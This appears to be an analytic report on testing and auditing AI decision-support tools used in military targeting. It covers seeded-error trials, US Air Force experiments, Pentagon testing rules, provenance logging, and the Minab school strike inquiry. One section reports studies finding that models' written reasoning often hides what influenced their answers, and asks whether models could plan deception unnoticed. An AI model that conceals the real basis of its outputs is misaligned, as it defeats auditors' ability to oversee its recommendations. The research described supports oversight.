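Ten seeded errors are enough to show that a check fails completely, but not to tell a good system from a mediocre one. To reliably detect an improvement in the catch rate from 60 to 80 percent, testers would need about 80 seeded errors in each version of the system. Even if staff catch all n errors, the true miss rate could be as high as about 3/n, so catching 30 out of 30 is compatible with missing one error in ten. To show that the system misses fewer than one in 100, staff would have to catch about 300 errors without a miss.

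These figures assume that the errors are independent, which they aren't if the same person handles several. The effective number is roughly n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ], where n is the total number of errors, m is the number each person sees, and ρ is the correlation between results from the same person. If ten analysts see four errors each and ρ is 0.2, the 40 errors are equivalent to about 25 independent ones. Adding analysts therefore helps more than giving the same analysts more errors.

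Seeding errors can also give a rough estimate of how many real errors remain unfound, a method the computer scientist Harlan Mills proposed for software in the 1970s. Suppose staff in the trial catch 60 percent of the seeded errors and also find nine real ones. If real errors are as easy to catch as seeded ones, those nine are 60 percent of the total, so there were 15 and six remain. The true number is probably higher, since testers tend to plant errors they already know how to recognise.

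### What the Air Force trials measured

The best-documented trials of AI decision support with real staff are the US Air Force's Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH) experiments. Each brings military crews and software developers together in Las Vegas for about two weeks.

In the summer of 2025, DASH 2 tested tools that choose a weapon system for an identified target. Six company teams and one military team watched crews work unassisted, then built tools and compared crews with and without them. According to the Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), the software made recommendations in under ten seconds, generated 30 times as many options as human-only teams and was about as accurate as people. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour.

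That is about 300 options for each problem. A person would need five hours to check them at one minute each. The Department of War also mentions an algorithm whose recommendations were valid 70 percent of the time, a rate that one adjustment would have raised above 90 percent. If 30 percent of the 300 options were invalid, the crew would have to avoid 90 of them.

In September 2025, DASH 3 tested a harder task, planning whole courses of action, such as moving aircraft whose base had been damaged. *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026) reports that people typically took around 19 minutes, and 48 percent of their plans were viable and tactically valid. The tools took under a minute, and 97 percent of the best tool's plans were valid. Henley also quotes "up to 90%" faster, which would mean about two minutes, so the two speed claims don't quite match.

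The 97 percent figure is for the best of several tools, while the 48 percent figure is for people in general. Neither figure comes with the number of plans it is based on, but small samples probably don't explain the gap. Even if people had produced only 25 plans, 12 of them valid, the confidence interval would be 30 to 67 percent.

Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026), which draws on an interview with programme leader Colonel John Ohlund, describes conditions that help explain the result. The organisers deliberately took the crews outside their normal training, and one participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The data were unclassified approximations of what crews normally use. Everybody received about 20 pages of documents, and people tended to forget the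 contents under pressure, while the best software retained them.

Before the experiment, the developers of the 97 percent tool had standardised all the data, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written passages into a form the software could use. This is probably the most important detail for judging handoffs, because people had already carried the information across the first interface, so the result shows how well the tool plans from clean input. In a war, reports would arrive faster than developers could tidy them. Ohlund also said that none of the tools was ready for operational use, and that generating courses of action is one of 13 steps towards an executable plan.

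A later experiment, MASH, came closer to testing interfaces. It was held in May 2026 and joined three decision functions, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*. One tool recommended what to do about a target, a second ranked the means of doing it, and a third added the supporting forces and built a plan. A government-owned program called an orchestrator passed data between the companies' tools.

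In *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*, Henley calls this integration a major breakthrough. A captain estimated that his team went from completing one task in 50 to 60 minutes to completing five or six in the same time. The number and quality of plans also rose in the second week. But developers were changing the tools between sessions while the crews gained practice, so the improvement can't be credited to either alone. The published account shows that the tools could exchange data, but it doesn't report how many caveats were preserved in the exchange or whether a wrong input at the first tool was caught by the third.

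The orchestrator makes such a test both easier and more necessary. If seven teams each supplied one tool for each of the three functions, users could assemble 343 chains (7 × 7 × 7). Testing the 21 tools separately would reveal little about how they work together. A well-chosen set of 49 chains would cover every pair of tools that could appear in the same chain, and 49 is few enough to test automatically.

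*DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* (Henley) describes a more recent DASH in which software made real-time comparisons of runs with and without the companies' tools. The organisers also changed the rules of engagement during the scenario. This change would make a good seeded test, because the organisers know exactly when it happened and could time how long each tool and each person kept using the old rules. The article includes no figures.

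### What the rules require

The most specific US rule is the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101*, which took effect on 9 December 2024 and covers operational testing (testing under realistic conditions). Testers must evaluate how an AI model interacts with other components, its users and the system as a whole, which amounts to a general requirement to test interfaces. If a system contains several models, testers must consider each one and their combined outcome.

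Some of the manual's other provisions come close to requiring seeded faults. Testers must keep an independent set of test data that developers never see and that allows for erroneous inputs. They must also evaluate whether users can recognise and respond to unexpected behaviour. But the manual sets no pass mark for these tests and does not require testers to measure how many caveats reach the decision-maker, so a programme could comply by running one light test of each interaction.

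The manual also excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning until suitable test procedures mature. It could therefore cover the image models that feed a system like Maven but not the language models that summarise their detections, even though summaries are among the places where caveats are most likely to disappear. Guidebooks, such as the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), provide some of the practical detail. Manuals set requirements and guidebooks explain how to meet them, according to a map of US test policy by CSIAC (2025), a Pentagon information centre.

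Congress added a second requirement in December 2025. U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (2025) orders the Pentagon to set up a team that will write a standard framework for assessing AI models. The deadlines are:

- 1 June 2026 for setting up the team
- 1 January 2027 for naming the organisations that will lead on each area of use
- 1 June 2027 for completing the framework
- 1 January 2028 for assessing all major AI systems

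A system is major if it has at least 500 users a year, supports military operations or other department functions, and is tied to an information system whose compromise would do serious harm. Maven, with more than 100,000 users, almost certainly qualifies.

Section 1533 requires procedures for testing models but does not mention interfaces, though the team may add other elements and could include them. The team may not be the most independent judge of Maven, because the law puts the Pentagon's chief AI officer in charge of it, and that officer's department also oversees Maven. Lawfare notes that the same act requires the intelligence agencies to set their own testing standards for common uses of AI. A record that passes from an intelligence database to a military planning tool could therefore move from one set of standards to another, and neither would necessarily cover the transfer.

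NATO's members agreed in 2021 that military AI should undergo testing and assurance throughout its life, for defined uses and through NATO or national procedures. A 2024 revision of the alliance's AI strategy called for shared arrangements for testing. Neither the 2021 agreement nor the 2024 revision specifies interface tests. At CWIX, an annual exercise in Poland, NATO members connect their command systems to test whether the systems can exchange data. This is valuable, but testing there is not a condition for putting an AI-DSS into service.

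Enforcement of the US manual depends partly on the Pentagon's Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), which reviews tests of the programmes on its oversight list. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered cuts to the office. Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon's testing-oversight office* (2025) reports a reduction from 94 employees to 30 civilians and 15 service members. A critical letter from members of Congress, published by the Office of Senator Warren (2026), cites the federal auditor's count of authorised civilian posts, which fell from 126 to 30. The oversight list shrank from 265 programmes to 173. On those figures, the number of programmes per authorised civilian post rose from about two to nearly six.

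Hegseth's memo described some of the office's work as redundant, and the letter quotes the memo's estimate of more than $300 million in savings a year. Former officials told Defense One that the cuts might weaken the office's second opinions without affecting safety. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that the changes streamlined some processes but left staff with more work than they could handle, sometimes in areas they did not know. Staff also lost access to test data for about two months.

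The services still test their own equipment, so the cuts need not mean fewer tests of individual parts. Tests of interfaces are more vulnerable, because a handoff between two services' systems may be nobody's main responsibility, and an office that oversees both is well placed to ask about it. Outsiders will also find it harder to tell whether anyone asked, because, according to the letter, the office had removed all its unclassified annual reports from its website by the end of July 2026.

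### Load, behaviour and updates

The slower pace of an exercise weakens good results much more than bad ones. An exercise with 20 problems an hour can't reproduce a war in which a headquarters strikes 1,000 targets on the first day, so a good result may not hold in combat. But if staff miss 40 percent of seeded errors when nobody is shooting at them, they are unlikely to do better under fire. Testers can also repeat the trial at increasing speed. If staff catch 80 percent of the errors at 50 files a day and 30 percent at 200, the commander knows roughly where the checks stop working, even if the real war is faster still. *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (Browne and Bailey, 2025) recommends tests across many scenarios, with people included, because a model can pass a single field demonstration and then fail on inputs unlike its training data.

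People are also likely to check more carefully when they know someone has planted errors. Part of this effect comes from how common the errors are. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searching cluttered images missed 7 percent of targets when half the images contained one, but 30 percent when 1 percent did. The invented trial planted errors in 10 percent of files, probably far more than staff would meet in practice, so its catch rate may be too high. Testing 40 errors at a rate of 1 percent would take 4,000 files and 20 days.

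Airport security tests screeners during ordinary work. Software occasionally inserts the image of a weapon into the X-ray of a real bag, and the screener learns afterwards that it was a test. Over months, this produces a large sample of how screeners perform when they don't know which bag is the test. Doing this with a live target list would be reckless, since a planted target that somebody forgot to remove could lead to a real strike. A military could instead plant faults over months of routine training, on a copy of the system with no link to weapons.

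Software updates are the hardest problem. A trial with 20 staff over two days takes 320 working hours, and no force will repeat that each time a model changes, but it can rerun the automated part. If a machine needs ten seconds for each file, one run of 300 seeded files takes 50 minutes, and engineers can compare the results with those of the previous version. Language models may produce different outputs from the same input, so each file needs several runs. The staff trial can wait until an update changes what people see or how the software reports uncertainty.

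Sofia and colleagues want certification to work similarly by 2029, with assessors approving changes incrementally instead of starting again. The Pentagon's manual already requires programmes to list the measures that testers must repeat when a system changes, and it counts a new data feed as a change. It also requires a plan for monitoring systems in use and support for reverting to an earlier version if problems appear.

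Monitoring can begin with simple measures, such as the share of records that arrive without a date or the share of recommendations that staff reject. If missing dates jump from 2 to 30 percent overnight, somebody has probably changed a connector. A falling rejection rate is harder to interpret, but rerunning the seeded faults would help show whether staff are still checking. A rerun would also expose a feed that has never carried dates, which would not stand out on a monitoring chart because its share of missing dates would stay constant.

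## Keeping and reading the record after a decision

Monitoring can show that dates have gone missing from thousands of records, but when one strike goes wrong, investigators need to know what happened to a single claim at every handoff on its way to the commander. They can find out only if the systems saved the details at the time, because analysts later correct databases, suppliers replace models, and witnesses remember events differently once they know the outcome.

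### What an auditor needs

To reconstruct a decision, an auditor needs to know:

- what each part received and sent on, including anything it discarded
- which version of each model was running, with what settings, and what the databases contained at that moment
- what was on each user's screen, and what the user could have seen only by clicking further
- who approved what, when, and what the approval meant
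- which warnings appeared, who saw them and who dismissed them

Updating a database can easily erase its earlier contents. An entry that reads "naval base" on the day of a strike may read "school" a month later, and an auditor who looks it up then will wonder how anyone could have made the mistake. Some databases preserve the earlier entry by storing both the period when each fact was true in the world and the period when the database contained it.

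Logging dismissed warnings matters because public accounts of the Minab strike disagree about what form the warnings took, and a log would show which account is right. It would also show whether anyone asked for software to compare old and new satellite images of this building pixel by pixel, as reviewers commonly do when they notice an anomaly. Albergotti raised that question in March, and the answer is unclear.

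All entries in the log have to use the same clock. Published times for the first shot at Gettysburg differ by half an hour. In a log with a discrepancy that large, a warning could appear to come after the shot it should have prevented.

Wei and Shu propose a state-owned audit layer that logs the model and its version, the prompts, the rules triggered, human interventions and the outcome. They don't mention logging what the user's screen showed. Without that record, an auditor could establish that a record's date reached the recommendation tool but not whether the commander saw it.

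### A sample record

PROV, a standard that the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) published in 2013, provides a common format for such a history. It uses three building blocks. An entity is a thing, such as an image or a map symbol. An activity uses entities and produces new ones, and an agent is a person, organisation or program with responsibility for an activity. The invented crane-truck case would look like this:

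| Time | Activity | Used | Produced | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 06:10:04 | Label image | Drone frame F1 | L1: launcher 0.82, crane truck 0.11 | Image model 4.2 |
| 06:10:05 | Filter labels | L1, threshold 0.80 | L2: launcher | Filter, settings file 17 |
| 06:10:09 | Fuse reports | L2, radio report R7 | S1: launcher, two sources, high confidence | Fusion program 2.9 |
| 06:12:30 | Validate | S1, F1, screen capture C1 | V1: label plausible | Analyst 14 |
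| 06:13:10 | Rank aircraft | V1, aircraft status | O1: aircraft at 4 and 15 minutes | Recommendation tool 6.1 |
| 06:14:00 | Approve strike | O1, screen capture C2 | Order | Commander |

In PROV's notation, the link that went wrong takes three short statements:

```
used(fuse1, R7, -)
wasGeneratedBy(S1, fuse1, 06:10:09)
wasDerivedFrom(S1, R7)
```

An auditor can follow these links backwards from the order to the radio report, and forwards from the report to every other symbol that depended on it. During a war, the forward search can reveal other targets with the same fault before anyone attacks them.

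PROV does not require anyone to record how good R7 was. Intelligence Community Directive 206 (ICD 206), the US rule on citing sources in analytic reports, fills part of that gap by calling for citations, descriptions of whatever affects a source's quality, and an overall summary of the sourcing. An ICD 206 description of R7 might read, "One intercepted call, nine days old, located only to the village." But the directive is about reports that people read. A database code or map symbol can reach a planner without such a description, so engineers would have to attach one as an attribute of the PROV entity.

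Investigators also need to know that nobody has altered the log. A common safeguard is to give each entry a digital fingerprint that depends on the one before:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ rᵢ)

Here rᵢ is the new entry, ‖ means "joined to", and H is a function that turns any text into a short fingerprint, which changes completely if one character of the text changes. Anyone who edits an old entry therefore has to change every later fingerprint. An outside body that holds a copy of the latest fingerprint can detect the edit without reading the secret entries. The method can't reveal an event that nobody logged, such as a doubt an analyst raised by telephone.

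### Replaying a decision with one handoff changed

With a complete record, auditors can rerun the same software on the stored inputs and change one handoff to see whether the outcome changes. They should first rerun the software without any changes, because if it doesn't reproduce the original output, something is missing from the record and later comparisons will be unreliable.

| Change to the crane-truck case | What the software then produces |
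|---|---|
| None | Launcher, two sources, high confidence; two aircraft on offer |
| Fusion rejects reports more than a day old | Launcher, one source; the same two aircraft |
| The map also shows the rejected label | Launcher, two sources, "crane truck 0.11"; the same two aircraft |
| The image model's score is recalibrated from 0.82 to 0.60 | No symbol and no aircraft, because 0.60 is below the threshold |

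Recalibrating the score removes the launcher from the map, so auditors can firmly conclude that this software would not have offered the strike with that score. If they drop the old radio call or show the other label, the software still offers the aircraft. Whether either change would have saved the truck depends on how the analyst and the commander would have responded, and auditors can't retest those two because both now know what the truck was. Auditors can show the altered screen to other staff, mixed in with unrelated cases, and count how many approve the strike. This measures how often similar people approve, but it doesn't establish what this commander would have done.

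Language models add another complication because they may answer differently each time. Suppose a model recommends a strike in 46 of 50 runs with the original handoff and in 12 of 50 with the corrected one, so that p₁ = 0.92 and p₀ = 0.24. The correction clearly matters on average. For the single run that actually happened, Jin Tian and Judea Pearl showed in 2000 that the chance that the correction would have prevented the recommendation lies between two limits:

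(p₁ − p₀)/p₁ ≤ chance ≤ (1 − p₀)/p₁

Here the limits are 74 and 83 percent, before allowing for the small number of runs. Limits below 0 percent are set to 0, and those above 100 percent are set to 100. The range remains because nobody can observe the same random run both with and without the correction.

Replay can mislead when either of two faults is enough to produce the same error. Suppose another tool lists any vehicle that has either two sources or a score above 0.80. The truck would stay on the list because of its score if only the old radio call were removed, and because of its two sources if only the score were lowered. An auditor who corrected one fault at a time would wrongly conclude that neither mattered. If the tool required both conditions, correcting either fault would have kept the truck off the list, and the replay would give no basis for dividing the blame between the two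 faults.

The stored inputs also stop being realistic if the change being tested would have led people to gather new ones. An analyst who saw "one source" might have sent the drone back for more pictures, which no log would contain. For the same reason, replay suits a handoff minutes before a strike better than it suits the 2019 note about the school at Minab. Auditors could attach the note to the official entry and check whether Maven would have flagged the building, but they could not replay what people might have done about the note over the next seven years.

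### What a model's written reasoning is worth

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a headquarters might file this text as the explanation for a recommendation. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the Pentagon to preserve such reasoning for auditors to examine. The text is worth keeping, but it may leave out what led the model to its answer.

In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tested whether a model's written reasoning discloses what influenced its answer. They added hints to multiple-choice questions and looked at cases where a model changed its answer to the one hinted at, almost certainly because of the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 percent of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39 percent. An auditor who relied on the written reasoning would usually have missed the hint's influence.

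Other research from the same year is more encouraging. The evaluation organisation METR and a Google DeepMind team led by Scott Emmons found that a model's written reasoning reveals much more when the task is too hard to do without writing out the steps. A model can hardly plan a complicated deception without leaving traces in the text, though it can follow a simple hint without mentioning it. These experiments used models that suppliers have since replaced, and none involved targeting. A database code that reads "naval base" works much like a simple hint, so a model may be influenced by it without mentioning it.

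Suppose a model recommends a building and writes about its fence and parked vehicles. Auditors can delete a code from the input and rerun the model. If it no longer recommends the building, the recommendation depended on that code, whatever the written reasoning said. Written reasoning is therefore most useful for suggesting what to change in a rerun. Suppliers often show customers only a model-written summary of the reasoning. The log should label it as a summary, because summaries can omit caveats too.

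Rosen and Anderson-Samways would go further and require the models that the Pentagon buys to produce faithful reasoning, which no supplier can yet guarantee. They also want suppliers to state how far their models can be interpreted. That request is easier to meet and would at least warn auditors of the limits.

### The Gettysburg and Minab inquiries

The public record of the two inquiries differs on almost every item an auditor would want.

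| | Gettysburg | Minab |
|---|---|---|
| Published findings | 152 pages, heavily redacted, after about a year | None after nine months |
| Sequence of events | Mostly to the minute, with some conflicts | No official times for reviews or approvals |
| What users saw | Operators' accounts of faulty IFF displays | Nothing about the Maven screen |
| Who decided | The captain, with named roles on the staff | Unnamed "senior commanders" |
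| Warnings | Calls to cease fire, and how long staff took to act | Unnamed sources' accounts of bypassed warnings |

The Gettysburg file is valuable partly because readers can use it to dispute the Navy's own summary, which leaves out the IFF faults the file describes. Nobody can check the competing explanations of Minab in this way.

Outsiders have reconstructed the effects of the Minab strike in more detail than the decision. Airwars (2026), in a record last updated in October, counts at least 157 dead and 95 wounded after at least two alleged US missiles hit the school and a pharmacy next to it. It also notes that the US military said the attack "correlated" with its strikes on the neighbouring base, without admitting responsibility. *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike*, an Associated Press reconstruction published in The Philadelphia Inquirer, adds that staff phoned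 parents to collect their children shortly before the explosions. Such work can establish who died but not what a planner had on the screen.

The US military normally assesses the results of a strike in three stages. Analysts first ask whether the strike hit and physically damaged the target, then whether the target can still function, and finally how the strike affected the enemy's wider system. A missile that lands on the listed coordinates can look like a success at the first stage even if the target list was wrong. The third stage is more likely to expose such a mistake because analysts, usually from the Defense Intelligence Agency, review all the relevant intelligence, including imagery.

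In July, Cohen reported for CNN, citing three unnamed sources, that the military had finished the first two stages within a week of the Minab strike and that these stages indicated US responsibility. Nobody had ordered the third stage by early July, which the sources called unprecedented for a noteworthy strike. They also said CENTCOM had "locked down" what the inquiry's interviews revealed so that only a handful of officers could see it, although commanders still planning strikes might have used it to avoid similar mistakes.

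An unnamed US official gave CNN a different explanation. The official said the inquiry was meant to replace the third stage and the two could not run at the same time, because the initial review had shown the need for a thorough investigation by a body independent of CENTCOM and of any agency with a role in the strike. One of CNN's sources replied that both could have happened at once. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, a summary from the same day, credits the complaint about the lockdown to "an official" and this defence to "one source", roughly the reverse of CNN's wording, so a reader could easily confuse the person criticizing the Pentagon with the one defending it.

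The official has a point about independence, because the DIA may have been responsible for the wrong database entry and its analysts would have been reviewing their own agency's work. But the inquiry is only partly independent itself. A general from outside CENTCOM led it, but CENTCOM received the findings and has held them since April. The claim that the two reviews could not overlap is also weak. After serious aircraft accidents, the US military commonly conducts a confidential safety investigation to prevent a repeat and a separate one to establish the facts for legal and public use. Two similar investigations of Minab could have protected the witnesses and still passed urgent lessons to the planners.

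CNN's sources suggested another motive, that senior leaders did not want a repeat of 2025. That year a third-stage DIA assessment of US strikes on Iran's nuclear sites contradicted President Trump's claim that they "obliterated" the programme, and the agency's director later lost his job. This is an allegation, but it points to a problem with any audit that must be ordered by people it might embarrass.

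No findings from the inquiry into the Minab school strike appear to be public as of early December 2026. OPB's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026) reported in March that investigators would interview everyone involved, from planners to those who carried out the strike. On 19 May, CENTCOM's commander said the investigation was "coming to an end", according to Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026). Lawmakers publicly demanded the findings on 13 July, as Stewart and Ali (2026) reported in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*. A letter from 25 Democratic senators, quoted by Common Dreams, also asked for a plan of "specific corrective actions". In October, Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report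 that Hegseth's advisers had told staff to expect no release before 3 November.

Nine months is not unusually long for a full report, since the Gettysburg file took about a year. But the military can admit fault much sooner. Less than a month after a US missile killed ten civilians in Kabul in August 2021, the Pentagon accepted responsibility and described what had happened. The official who spoke to CNN attributed the delay at Minab to failures that went back years and involved many layers. That could justify more time for the full explanation, but not for a basic account of who fired.

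### Secrecy, suppliers, volume and hindsight

A complete decision log would be valuable to an enemy because it would reveal what each sensor can see and what commanders tend to overlook. This is a strong reason to restrict access and redact the public version, but a weaker reason to publish nothing, since the Navy published a useful file about a warship's defences. Inspectors with security clearances could read the full log, and the fingerprint method would let them confirm later that a published extract matched it.

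Suppliers' secrecy is harder to work around. Wei and Shu warn that an operator who can see a model only through the supplier's documentation may be unable to reconstruct why the model suppressed or changed an output. Suppliers can also update a model or withdraw it. Maven has already replaced Claude, so replaying a recommendation that used Claude would require the old version with its old settings. The Pentagon could require suppliers in their contracts to keep retired versions available to auditors for several years, without making them hand over the models themselves.

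Keeping these records would take less storage than one might expect. Brian Hudson writes in *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) that Maven supported almost all of 13,500 US strikes in Iran. If each strike's record held 1 megabyte of text and 50 megabytes of screen captures, the records would total about 690 gigabytes, which fits on one ordinary disk. Ten hours of video per strike, at 2 gigabytes an hour, would add 270 terabytes, which is still modest for a large military. Records of rejected targets would add more.

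Reading the logs takes far more effort than keeping them. At four hours per strike, reading 13,500 records would take 27 people a year. Auditors could instead read a random sample of 300 in 1,200 hours. If they found no serious handoff error in the sample, the rate across all the records would probably be below 1 percent. They could also read every case with reported civilian harm.

Auditors will also judge the same evidence more harshly if they know that the strike killed children. In a 1991 study by Robert Caplan, Karen Posner and Frederick Cheney, 112 anaesthetists assessed case histories that were identical except for how badly the patient had been harmed. When the harm was changed from temporary to permanent, the share of ratings that called the care appropriate fell by 31 percentage points. Giving auditors a mix of records from successful and failed strikes, with the outcomes removed,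 would reduce this bias.

Auditors can also check how often a warning was attached to successful strikes. If the warning that CENTCOM reportedly bypassed was attached to 90 percent of Iranian targets, and nearly all of those targets were correctly identified, ignoring it was less reckless than it looks from Minab alone. The warning would still have been a reason to check places where civilians might be.

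### Mandatory logs and legal review

Rosen and Anderson-Samways propose adding requirements for logging and legal review of AI-DSS to the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons. Hudson wants a rule requiring a pause, an independent audit and a public accounting after grave civilian harm. Existing rules are looser. The Pentagon's 2020 AI principles call for auditable methods and data sources but don't specify what to log for each decision. The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, but it exempts systems built or used exclusively for military purposes.

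The proposal for legal review draws on Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which requires states to examine whether any new "weapon, means or method of warfare" would be unlawful. The United States has not joined the protocol, though the Pentagon reviews its weapons under its own policy. Supporters such as the legal scholar Klaudia Klonowska argue that software can influence an attack enough to warrant the same review.

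One objection is that "means of warfare" has no clear boundary. If ranking software is a means of warfare, a spreadsheet of targets might be one too, and lawyers would have to decide which of Maven's frequent updates needed a new review. Reviewers also examine a tool in its normal use before deployment, so they could find a ranking function lawful without ever checking the one building whose code is ten years out of date. Review makes more sense for functions that change what people decide, such as a new default or a filter that hides options, than for every update.

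Mandatory logs have drawbacks. Officers who expect a prosecutor to read every entry may write defensively or voice their doubts only by telephone, as happened with the doubts about the Belgrade target. Typing reasons for each decision would also leave less time for checking. At one minute per target, 1,000 targets would take nearly 17 hours of staff time. Software can record inputs, versions, screens and clicks automatically, so a sensible rule would require written reasons only when someone overrides a warning or rejects a recommendation.

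A mandatory pause is more contentious. An enemy could try to trigger one by faking civilian deaths or by placing civilians near a target, and stopping every operation could endanger troops under attack. A pause limited to fixed targets that share the suspected fault would be much less risky. After Minab, such a pause could have covered every building whose official entry relied on equally old images. With a working provenance record, staff could have listed those buildings the same day.
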